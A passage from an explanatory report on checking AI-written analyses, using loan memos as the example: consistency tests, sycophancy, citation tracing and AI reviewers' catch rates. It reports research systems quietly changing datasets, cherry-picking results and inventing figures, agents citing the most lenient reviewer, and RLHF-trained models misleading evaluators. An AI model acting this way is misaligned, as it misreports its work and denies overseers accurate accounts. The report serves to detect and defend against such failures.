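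| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.50 |

The persistent gap can exceed the average gap because it covers fewer items and squaring gives large gaps more weight. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but GLM's answers mostly scattered around the consistent values, so averaging several runs would reduce its inconsistency. Much of Gemini's inconsistency remained across Potash's different wordings of the question. The intervals are wide because this part of the test used only 83 gaps per model.

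All seven models passed simpler checks. The probabilities they gave for a set of alternatives typically added up to within 0.02 of 1. The models also did well when the evidence was numerical and the task was a plain calculation. The largest gaps came from items that described the evidence in words such as "usually" and had several linked claims, which is closer to what a loan memo contains.

### Whether consistent answers are more accurate

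Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. The questions came from prediction sites and news articles, and all had known outcomes, so the researchers could compare each forecaster's consistency with its Brier score. A positive correlation in the table means more consistent forecasters were more accurate. A check counted as failed if $V$ was at least 0.01, the score for forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5.

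| Check | o1-mini's failures, prediction sites | o1-mini's failures, news | Correlation with accuracy, prediction sites | Correlation with accuracy, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Ordering | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Total probability | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks | – | – | 0.62 | 0.49 |

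The conditional check predicted accuracy best on prediction-site questions and was one of the best predictors on news questions, while the negation check's correlation with accuracy had opposite signs on the two sets. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters and that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Even the error rate on a general knowledge exam correlated with forecasting error, at 0.55 and 0.38.

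The total probability check hardly distinguished good forecasters from bad ones here, but it did identify doubtful answers in Potash's experiment, which compared answers from the same model. Answers with a gap above 0.5 had errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as those with a gap of 0.1 or less. Some of this difference is automatic, because two figures that are far apart can't both be close to the truth, but the gap still helps a lender decide which answers to check.

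When two answers conflict, there is no general rule for which to keep. On Gemini's most inconsistent items, the figure implied by the separate answers was closer to the truth 64% of the time, compared with only 28% for Haiku.

Forcing the answers to agree doesn't solve the problem either. Paleka and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini's forecasts with the consistent prices that the bettor's trades would produce. The new forecasts did better on the checks used to correct them, but they didn't reliably do better on other checks or become more accurate. Yuan and colleagues had more success with the method described earlier, which compared the reasoning behind related forecasts as well as the numbers.

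### Reversed comparisons

Reversing a comparison is a simple way to check claims that aren't probabilities. A model that answers "yes" to both "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" has contradicted itself. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs, asking each question ten times and requesting step-by-step reasoning. The questions covered facts such as locations and film release dates.

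Some models systematically answered "yes" to both questions or "no" to both, with a plausible argument each time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, answered "no" in 198 of 200 runs when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The reason given in the response that the researchers print was that a place in the Northern Hemisphere can't be south of one in the Southern Hemisphere. The answer to the reversed question should therefore have been "yes", but it was "no" in 126 of 200 runs. The argument this time was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

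In other cases the facts changed instead, so that the same film had different release dates depending on the order of the question.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as a failure only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors followed a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question. GPT-4o mini failed on 13.49% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on 0.04%, or two pairs. When the researchers generated many more responses for the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still met the standard.

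The researchers interpret the pattern as a model settling on an answer and then finding reasons for it, but they acknowledge that the question's wording may instead affect which facts the model recalls. Either way, the model's argument does not reliably show where its answer came from.

Ambiguous questions can produce false alarms in this test. An earlier version of the study had failure rates of 3.2 to 19.6%, and removing ambiguous pairs lowered the range to 0.04 to 13.5%. A false alarm can also occur when two companies have equal margins, because "no" is then the correct answer to both questions.

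### Asking "are you sure?"

Many people test an answer by challenging it in the same conversation. The model often changes its answer, but the change may have little to do with uncertainty about the first one. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2023 experiment by Laban and colleagues, asking only "are you sure?" reversed an average of 46% of classifications across ten models and seven tasks.

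One reason models tend to agree with users is that human raters reward agreement during training, according to work by Sharma and colleagues cited in *Not One Belief* (2026). A challenge also suggests that the user thinks the answer is wrong, and a model can defer to the user without finding a fault in its reasoning. When Gupta and colleagues added a specific alternative answer to the challenge, the share of replies that matched that answer rose by 14 to 50 percentage points. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that more aggressive challenges produced more agreement, even though an angry tone isn't evidence of a mistake.

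Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, separated the effect of a user's objection from ordinary variation. They replayed conversations with eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In each, the model had already answered, and the user objected and asked it to answer again. A control version left out only the objection. On some moral questions where Claude Sonnet 5 had given the same verdict in all 21 earlier runs, an objection could still raise the share of changed verdicts by 17.5 percentage points over the control. The earlier runs had shown no sign of doubt on these questions, so deference is a better explanation for the changes than uncertainty.

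Moral questions have no agreed answers, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to an objection by redoing the calculation. For four of the six polite objections, 70% to 91% of its replies showed working, up from 15%, and 85% to 94% of those replies ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any working, and when the user stated the opposite answer, it was more likely to drop a correct answer than a wrong one. In one reply it announced a recalculation but showed no working and gave a new wrong number.

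A challenge can therefore help, depending on how often it repairs wrong answers and spoils right ones. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a simple formula. If a share $a$ of the original answers is right, a share $c$ of the wrong ones gets corrected and a share $k$ of the right ones gets dropped, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak$$

The challenge raises accuracy only if the model's original accuracy $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$, where $c$ is the share of wrong answers it corrects and $k$ is the share of right answers it drops. When the small open model Qwen3-4B could write up to 1,024 tokens in reply, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and dropped 13.6% of its right ones. The break-even point is therefore 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.136), or 76%. The model's original accuracy was below that, at 66%, and the challenge raised it by 5.7 points. With replies limited to 96 tokens, the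 model corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and accuracy fell slightly.

The same model also dropped 11.3% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%. Lee tested only small models on multiple-choice questions, so these rates may not apply to larger models, but the formula still applies. The better a model is at a task, the more right answers it can drop when challenged.

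Fresh runs are a better test of how uncertain an answer is than challenging the answer. If the lender does challenge an answer, it should avoid suggesting an alternative, leave room for a full reply, and accept a change only if the reply contains a new reason or calculation that someone can check.

### A procedure for three claims

The lender can apply these checks to the three claims that matter most to the recommendation. A claim belongs on the list if the recommendation would change were it false. For each one, the lender writes a reversed version, a version on another scale and a conditional version:

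| Claim in the memo | Reversed | Rescaled | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company has a 10% chance of defaulting within a year. | How likely is it that the company will not default within a year? | Out of 1,000 companies in this position, how many would default within a year? | How likely is a default if the biggest customer renews its contract? And if it doesn't? |
| The biggest customer has an 80% chance of renewing. | How likely is it that the customer will not renew? | Out of 50 customers like this, how many would renew? | How likely is renewal if a rival offers a lower price? And if none does? |
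| The company's 12% margin is higher than its main rival's. | Is the rival's margin higher than the company's? | How much profit does each make per $1,000 of sales? | If the company's margin is 12%, is it higher than the rival's? |

Before asking the questions, the lender should write down how the answers must fit together and check whether they could differ without contradicting each other. For example, a model can consistently predict that a borrower will pay late but not default, because a late payment may not count as a default. The lender should also word the questions neutrally, since hints about the answer it hopes for can shift an analysis, as described earlier.

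The lender then asks each question in a new session, along with the original one, and attaches the same accounts but not the memo. Huang and Zhang found that models changed an answer already in the conversation less often than fresh runs would have produced a different one, so including the memo could make the answers look more consistent than they are.

Suppose that the model puts the risk of default at 5% if the customer renews and 60% if it doesn't. With an 80% chance of renewal, the overall risk should be 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%, not 10%. Before treating the six-point gap as a contradiction, the lender repeats the whole set of questions and calculates the gap each time. Five sets might give either of these results:

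| | Gaps in percentage points | Average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 5, 7, 6, 8, 4 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Possibly noise | −9, 20, 2, 15, 2 | 6 | 5.2 |

The standard error is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by the square root of their number. With only five gaps, an average more than about three standard errors from zero is unlikely to be due to chance. If the average is closer to zero, the lender needs more runs. For yes-or-no questions, the lender can count the answers instead. If the model answers "yes" all five times to both versions of the margin question, it clearly contradicts itself. A three-to-two split on each version is mainly a sign that the answers are unstable.

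The table adds 11 questions to the original three, making 14 in total, or 70 short runs if the lender asks each five times. Potash paid about $4 for 1,590 questions to GPT-6.1 Sol at a discounted rate, though attaching a set of accounts would cost more. The lender can add the answers to its claim table and go back to the documents for any conflict that persists. If the default figures conflict, it might check how much of the company's income comes from that one customer.

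### Coherent and wrong

A model can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster answering 50% to every question would pass the negation, paraphrase and total probability checks. Fluri and colleagues found fewer contradictions in bail decisions than in forecasts, presumably because each case had only a few features and the model could apply a simple rule. But a bad rule, such as refusing bail to everyone, can also produce consistent decisions.

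In Potash's results, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the figures implied by its other answers by only 0.08 log-odds on average, but they differed from the true values by 0.34, or about eight percentage points near 50%. Some of that error comes from converting words like "usually" into numbers.

If the borrower's accounts leave out a debt, as in the earlier example, the model's answers about default may be perfectly consistent with one another and still all be far too optimistic.

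## Tracing claims to evidence, and why first readings miss the faults

Linked questions only compare a model's answers with each other, so they can't show whether the answers rest on anything outside the model. To check that, the lender has to trace the memo's claims to their evidence. This means opening the source document at the right passage or, for a claim the system calculated, opening the work record, which contains the code, logs, data and intermediate outputs the system used to write its report.

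Tracing takes much longer than reading, and a lender who has just finished a clear, well-organised memo may not see the need for it.

### Why a first reading is reassuring

A sensible structure, exact figures and a source for every claim in a junior analyst's memo are some evidence of careful work, because an analyst who had skipped the work would struggle to produce them. A language model can easily produce them whether or not it did the work.

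Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, tested an early system that designs machine-learning experiments, runs them and writes papers about them. It produced seven papers of six to eight pages, most of them with tables or charts. Four contained wrong or invented numbers. In one case the system claimed to have developed an energy-efficient method. Its evidence included a 0.9% fall in training time, from 116 to 115 seconds, but memory use had gone up. Beel and colleagues compare the output to that of a student rushing to finish an assignment, "formally structured but careless in execution".

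Citations can reassure readers in the same way. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Venkit and colleagues on how readers often treat the mere presence of a citation as proof.

People also tend to judge a memo one paragraph at a time, although the recommendation may need several paragraphs to be right at once. Suppose that it depends on five claims, each with a 90% chance of being true. If the errors are independent, all five are true only 59% of the time ($0.9^5$). Without assuming independence, the chance lies somewhere in the range

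$$1-\sum_i (1-p_i)\;\le\; P(\text{all true})\;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that claim $i$ is true. Here that is 50% to 90%. A reader who finds every paragraph probably right could therefore be holding a recommendation whose support is close to a coin toss. And even if all five claims are true, they may not be enough to justify the conclusion.

Training may add to the problem. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models to give the kinds of answers that people rated highly. People who can't check an answer may approve one that is merely convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) concluded that an imperfect reward of this kind taught models to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. They also trained models with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers and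 for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the perfect reward didn't encourage good explanations, so the model's explanations were mostly unconvincing and evaluators chose "unsure".

Those models are old, and the experiments don't show how strong the tendency is in current ones. More recent evidence concerns AI reviewers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which changing a paper's rhetoric, but not its content, changed the scores AI reviewers gave it. Tuning a system to please such reviewers may therefore make its papers more persuasive without improving the research.

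### Tracing one number

In February 2025, the analyst Benedict Evans checked a sample report that OpenAI was using to advertise its new Deep Research agent. The report included a table of smartphone adoption by country, which cited Statcounter and Statista. In *The Deep Research problem*, Evans followed up one entry, which split the Japanese market into 69% iOS (iPhones) and 31% Android.

| Question | What Evans found |
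|---|---|
| Does Statcounter give 69%? | It hadn't for over a year. |
| Does Statista give 69%? | Statista republishes other firms' data. Its source, the research firm Kantar Worldpanel, gave 36% iOS and 63% Android, almost the reverse. |
| Do these sources measure adoption? | Statcounter measures traffic, which overstates phones that people use heavily, such as iPhones. Kantar's figures moved by up to 20 percentage points from month to month, which is strange for a count of phones that people own. |
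| Is there a better source? | A Japanese regulator's survey put the phones in use at about 47% iOS and 53% Android. |
| What does "adoption" mean? | It could mean sales, phones in use, share of use or spending on apps. |

The request was ambiguous, the agent's sources were poorly suited to it, and the number the agent gave did not appear in them. Someone who only checked that the table had citations would have missed all of this. Even opening Statista's page was not enough, because the data came from elsewhere. Evans distinguishes whether the sources give that figure from whether the sources are right, two questions that are easy to confuse.

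This was one of the first deep research systems, so its mistakes are weak evidence of how often current systems make similar ones. The questions in the table still apply to any figure with a citation.

### When the quotation is genuine

A system can make tracing easier by copying the exact passage that supports each claim. Software can then confirm that the passage appears in the source, but someone still has to judge whether it establishes the claim.

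Zhang and colleagues measured these two things separately. They used a model to help write 222 artificial questions based on four American guidelines on preventing heart disease and treating high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Fourteen models each received the same relevant guideline sections and had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. Software compared the quotations with the guidelines, allowing for ellipses and small differences in formatting. Then an AI judge, which saw only the question, the claim and its quotations, decided whether the quotations supported every point of the claim.

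| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims that the quotation at least partly supports | Claims that it fully supports | Fully supported after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

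Haiku's main problem was inaccurate copying, and only 69% of its citations passed the check on wording. Opus 5 copied perfectly and its quotations were nearly always relevant, but they often supported only part of the claim. A loan memo might state that the biggest customer's contract "runs until 2028 and guarantees at least $5 million a year", and quote the contract: "This agreement expires on 31 December 2028." The quotation is real and the date matches, so a hurried reader may not notice that it doesn't support the $5 million guarantee.

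When Zhang and colleagues searched the sections that Opus 5 had read, they found passages that fully supported most of the claims its quotations had not (last column). The 37.1% therefore mainly reflects poor selection of quotations and is not the share of claims that were true. The 15% of claims still without full support may also be true. The figures depend on the AI judge, although the researchers validated it against human judgements.

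A lender can deal with partial support by splitting each important claim into its smallest parts and looking for a passage that supports each one. It should also read the text around the quotation. Even an accurate quotation would be badly misleading if the next clause of that contract let the customer leave with 90 days' notice.

### What a finished report can leave out

Claims based on the system's own calculations may have no source passage to check. *The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) examined two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The research problem was to predict whether a row of coloured shapes satisfied a hidden rule. Luo and colleagues invented it so that the systems could not have seen it in training.

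In one experiment, the researchers reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Even a method that had learned the rule perfectly should agree with only about 80% or 70% of those labels, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had looked at the test answers. Neither system seems to have done that, but both sometimes changed the data they were given. The study's preprint (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) lists the runs one by one. In one of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs, the paper reported a score of 71.0%, where the ceiling was 70%, and the code showed that the system had used only a subset of the data. In another run, the system created its own dataset, with the explanation in its log that this would speed up training or prototyping. Neither paper disclosed the change. The AI Scientist v2 shrank or replaced the data in five of its runs, and its papers did not always mention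 this.

The paper from the run with the invented dataset reported an accuracy of 66.0%, well below the ceiling, so its readers would have had no reason to be suspicious.

The systems also chose which experiments to write up in a way that favoured lucky results. Researchers normally keep test data aside for one final check, because picking the best of several test scores tends to overstate the winner's performance. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments, ranked by how well they had done in training and validation, and then reversed the order of their test scores. Agent Laboratory picked the top-ranked candidate 78.5% of the time before the reversal and 43.5% after it. The AI Scientist v2 picked the worst candidate nearly half the time after the reversal. A paper about the chosen experiment need not contain any sign that the other four existed.

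Some selection is part of a system's normal operation. Jr. AI Scientist, which Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) describe in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, starts from a published method and modifies it until it beats the original, for up to 50 rounds. The rounds may find real improvements, but each is also another chance of a lucky result, as when someone reruns an analysis until it gives the preferred answer. A reader should therefore know how many rounds there were. An AI reviewer gave the system's papers an average score of 5.75, compared with 2.75 to 3.30 for three earlier systems, but its developers also report problems with citations, interpreting results and detecting fabricated descriptions.

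Luo and colleagues tested how much the work record helps an AI checker find five kinds of fault, using a set that was half flawed and half sound. The checker saw either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code. The last two columns below are calculated from the published accuracies and F1 scores (which combine precision and recall), assuming both cover the whole set.

| What the checker saw | Accuracy | Flawed cases it flagged | Sound cases it wrongly flagged |
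|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 53.7% | about 34% | about 26% |
| Paper, logs and code | 81.5% | about 79% | about 16% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%, so the paper alone was almost useless to the checker. This doesn't measure what a human expert could find in the same papers. The researchers planted some of the faults and gave the checker rules written for exactly these faults, so it would probably do worse on unfamiliar ones. Miyai and colleagues criticise the preprint for covering only early systems that lacked modern coding agents. But the main result doesn't depend much on the quality of the systems or the checker, because nobody can find a change of dataset in a document that leaves it out. Balaji and colleagues' comparison of code with written reports, described earlier, supports this.

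### When the numbers are right and the conclusion is not

The work record makes it possible to check more, but it does not show whether the research is good. FARS, an automated research system from the company Analemma, saves its plans, code, logs and results. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *FARS* that the system wrote 166 papers on artificial intelligence in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each. Before writing a paper, one of its agents links every central claim to the experiments that support it. Afterwards, the system checks the numbers in the text against the saved results.

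Volunteer reviewers, nearly all of them experienced, then assessed 140 of the papers. They could see the work record and were told to look for eight kinds of integrity problem, such as invented citations, results that nobody could verify and methods that differed from the code. They flagged 39 papers, or 27.9%, despite the system's own checks. This figure is rough because 45 of the papers had just one reviewer, and more reviewers might have found more problems or raised more false alarms.

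The reviewers gave the papers an average of 2.46 out of 4 for presentation, 2.15 for soundness and 2.00 for contribution, which fits the idea that AI systems write better than they investigate. But presentation does not seem to have swayed the reviewers much. Their overall ratings correlated most strongly with contribution (0.74) and least with presentation (0.45), and only 17.7% of the reviews rated a paper good enough to accept. Good presentation is probably less likely to mislead an expert who has time and the raw results than someone who reads the paper once.

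Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe a failure that is harder to trace. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for computing. The researchers who had written those papers graded the results as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

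One agent had to find a way to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it is suited to. It tried several signals from inside the model, none of which worked well, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The failures were only weak evidence against the signals the agent hadn't tried.

Checking the numbers would not have exposed this, because the gap was between the evidence and the conclusion. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no misreported results in the final papers. Subordinate agents had invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent caught every case and supplied a script to reproduce the results. In the other project, on the personas that language models adopt, an AI reviewer pointed out a similar gap. The agent had trained a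 model on a harmless tone and reported that the model did not learn harmful actions, a result the reviewer called "close to definitional".

The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance through fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but it listed them alongside minor complaints, and the agents gave both about the same weight. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until they could describe the paper as honest. They did not redesign the weak experiments, although both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. In their final reports, both cited the favourable verdict of the most lenient reviewing tool they had used.

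A caveat identifies a weak point without fixing it, though readers may take it as a sign of care, and sometimes it is. Adding "this assumes that the biggest customer renews" to a loan memo doesn't make the customer more likely to renew. In these two papers the caveats also made the text harder to follow, so an unsound analysis doesn't always read well. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, complained that the hedging often obscured what the agent had done and found.

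Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed instead, which may have encouraged the sweeping negative conclusion. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same problems.

### How to reread an analysis

Evans objects that the system saves him no time if he has to check every number in a table. He is right about tables in which a client might use any entry, and compiling such a table from the original sources may be just as quick. A loan memo is different because it ends in one recommendation, and most of its claims could be false without changing that recommendation.

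Starting from the conclusion and working backwards makes better use of that advantage than checking a few citations at random. If six of a memo's 60 citations are bad, someone who opens five at random has a 58% chance of finding nothing wrong, and may spend the time checking details that don't affect the conclusion.

**List what the conclusion needs.** The lender writes down the recommendation and every claim that would change it if false, including claims that the memo takes for granted. It then supposes that all of them are true and asks whether the recommendation would follow. This takes a few minutes, requires no documents, and would have exposed the leap from a few failed signals to all possible ones. An invented memo that recommends approval might give this list:

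| What the recommendation needs | Support in the memo | What to open |
|---|---|---|
| The biggest customer is committed until 2028. | A quotation from the contract | The whole contract, especially the clauses on ending it |
| Customers take less than 60 days to pay, on average. | "52 days", from the agent's analysis of invoices | The code and the original list of invoices |
| Debt is no more than 3.5 times yearly earnings. | "3.1 times", from the accounts | The accounts, and the definition of debt |
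| The company has no other debts. | None | A credit register or the bank statements |

**The lender opens the evidence for each item.** For a document, the lender checks that the passage exists, that it supports every part of the claim, and that the source is in a position to know. If the source got its information elsewhere, the lender goes to the original. For a calculation, the lender needs the work record, which it should request along with the analysis. If the provider won't supply it, the lender should treat the result as unsupported unless it can reproduce the result from the data.

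**Recompute one central number.** The best choice is a number that would reverse the recommendation if it moved by a plausible amount. The lender should start from the original data and avoid following the system's code, because copying its steps could copy its mistakes. Suppose that the list has 400 invoices. Customers have paid 340 of them, after an average of 52 days, and the other 60 have been outstanding for an average of 150 days so far. The average over all the invoices is then at least

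$$\frac{340 \times 52 + 60 \times 150}{400} = 66.7 \text{ days}$$

and it will rise further while those bills stay unpaid. The agent's arithmetic was correct, but it had left out the slowest payers.

**Readers can find some faults by looking for what is missing.** A lender who can't read code could still have found this fault by comparing the 400 invoices on the list with the 340 in the analysis. Readers can also ask how many versions of the analysis the system tried, which supplied files it never opened, and what an experienced colleague would expect to see in such a memo but wouldn't find.

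Sometimes the error is in the source itself. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes an agent that turned a published scientific model into software. The original paper had omitted a term from an equation, and so did the agent. The code was valid and matched its source, so comparing the two would not have revealed the omission. The developers discovered it only through critical human review and extensive testing. In a second project, an agent reading measurements off a published chart invented some of them. A lender should therefore check any figures a system takes from a chart, and compare the borrower's accounts with a source the borrower did not write.

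A reader can stop checking when a claim that the conclusion depends on fails. In the example, the lender can stop at the payment figure, before looking into the debts, because the recommendation needs an average below 60 days and no later check could make up for the failure of that figure. The loan may still be a good one, and the lender could find other evidence for it, but the memo no longer supports that conclusion.

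The lender can then send the memo back and name the specific fault. It should accept the revision only if the system has found better evidence, corrected the calculation and its consequences, or changed the recommendation. If the new version still recommends approval and only adds that "payment times exclude outstanding invoices", the recommendation still lacks support. The revision may also contain new errors, so the lender has to trace any changed claim that the recommendation depends on.

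## How many errors checkers catch

Anyone who passes a memo to a checker, whether a person or a model, needs to know two things about it: how many real faults it misses, and how many of the faults it reports aren't there. Suppose that half of a lender's memos contain a serious error, and that a checker flags 70% of those memos and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Among the memos that it passes, the share with a serious error is

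$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 25\%$$

A clean result therefore halves the risk that a memo is flawed. If the checker flagged only 30% of the flawed memos, 44% of the memos it passed would be flawed, and a clean result would lower the risk only slightly.

### Errors planted in research papers

Researchers usually measure the miss rate by planting known errors in sound documents. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, with help from Claude. The first set was so obvious that the models caught nearly everything, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting text. One paper lost a sentence explaining how its main measure was calculated. Some of the results were:

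| System | Errors caught | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink (commercial reviewer) | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extended thinking | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial reviewer) | 30 | 125 | subscription |

Together, the systems caught 93 errors. Running the same general-purpose model three times found no additional errors, although Litvak did not try different temperatures. A lender with money for a second check should therefore spend it on a different model.

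All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statements about preregistration (publishing the analysis plan in advance) and about having reported every measure and exclusion. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported the best one, but no system flagged this possibility.

These catch rates have several weaknesses. Litvak used a model to match comments to the planted errors, and only spot-checked the matches and the errors themselves. The study did not measure false alarms, so it's unknown how many of GPT-5.5's roughly 51 comments per paper were right. Real papers may also contain a different mix of errors.

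*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. GPT-5.5 caught the most of any one model, 71.6% of the errors, when run in OpenAIReview, a program that reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary. With a single prompt, the same model caught 59.8%. Six models together caught 83.3%.

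The match with Litvak's 71 is probably partly a coincidence, since a catch rate depends on how hard the planted errors are. Some of the planted errors may also not be real errors. When Nguyen and colleagues examined 40 of theirs by hand, they judged 33 valid, two not true errors and five ambiguous. If the same proportion of the whole set were valid (82.5%), the best system's catch rate on valid errors could be as high as 87% (71.6 / 82.5), assuming everything it caught was valid.

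A checker's results also depend on its instructions. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and had the systems review both the altered papers and unaltered copies. Each cell below gives the share of planted errors caught in the astrophysics papers, then the share of criticisms of unaltered papers that automated judges found clearly false.

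| Model | 27-word prompt | 471-word prompt | 5,946-word prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% / 8.7% | 68.9% / 17.1% | 61.3% / 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% / 1.0% | 52.5% / 19.3% | 53.3% / 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% / 7.0% | 20.9% / 27.3% | 37.3% / 5.6% |

The shortest prompt was just a request for a referee report. The middle one listed four kinds of error to look for, which increased both the errors caught and the false alarms. The longest added detailed instructions for finding those errors and produced fewer false alarms than the middle one, except on the machine-learning papers, where the two produced about the same number.

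A checker that can access sources won't necessarily open them. On the astrophysics set, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could download the cited papers but never did, and it caught at most 26.7% of the citation errors. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, which has to read the cited papers, caught 46.7%.

### Why missing text is hard to notice

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested omissions in about the easiest way possible, by giving models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asking which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2%, and no model exceeded 40% on code. When the researchers inserted lines into poems instead, the three models they tried scored nearly 99.5%.

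Fu and colleagues suggest that a model's attention mechanism, which weighs the parts of a text against each other, has nothing to attend to where text is missing. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised the scores by an average of 35.7%, which supports this explanation. The models tested are old. An ordinary file-comparison program would find all the missing text, but a lender checking a memo has no complete version to compare it with.

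More recent tests have found the same weakness. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed, added or altered a fact in summaries of medical consultations. A model then scored the summaries against the transcript. Across eight versions of the test, it ranked a summary with added or altered content below the sound version 79 to 94% of the time. For omissions, the figure was 50 to 63%, where 50% is chance. Neither rewording the request nor taking votes produced a usable detector.

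Checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one was in the note. One version flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the sound ones. A version that did everything in a single call flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both versions still missed most omissions, especially when another part of the note repeated the missing fact. Fox works for Composo, a company that runs such checks commercially. The eight basic versions had no reasoning allowance, so other settings may do better.

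A lender can do something similar with a loan memo by listing every loan, guarantee and lawsuit in the borrower's documents and looking for each one in the memo. Checking whether the memo mentions a specific item, such as a 2024 equipment loan, is much easier than checking whether anything is missing.

### Faults that are not there

The best evidence on false alarms comes from experts. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and others from agents running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could make up to five per paper. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct and, if so, whether it mattered and had enough evidence behind it.

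The raters judged 86.2% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, 83.7% of Claude's and 81.9% of Gemini's. The figure was 92.3% for the human reviewer they rated best on each paper and 79.1% for the one they rated worst. But 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms passed all three tests, compared with 48.2% of the best human reviewer's, because its correct criticisms more often concerned something important.

These percentages are imprecise because two scientists judging the same criticism disagreed about its correctness 14.2% of the time, about as often as GPT-5.2 was wrong.

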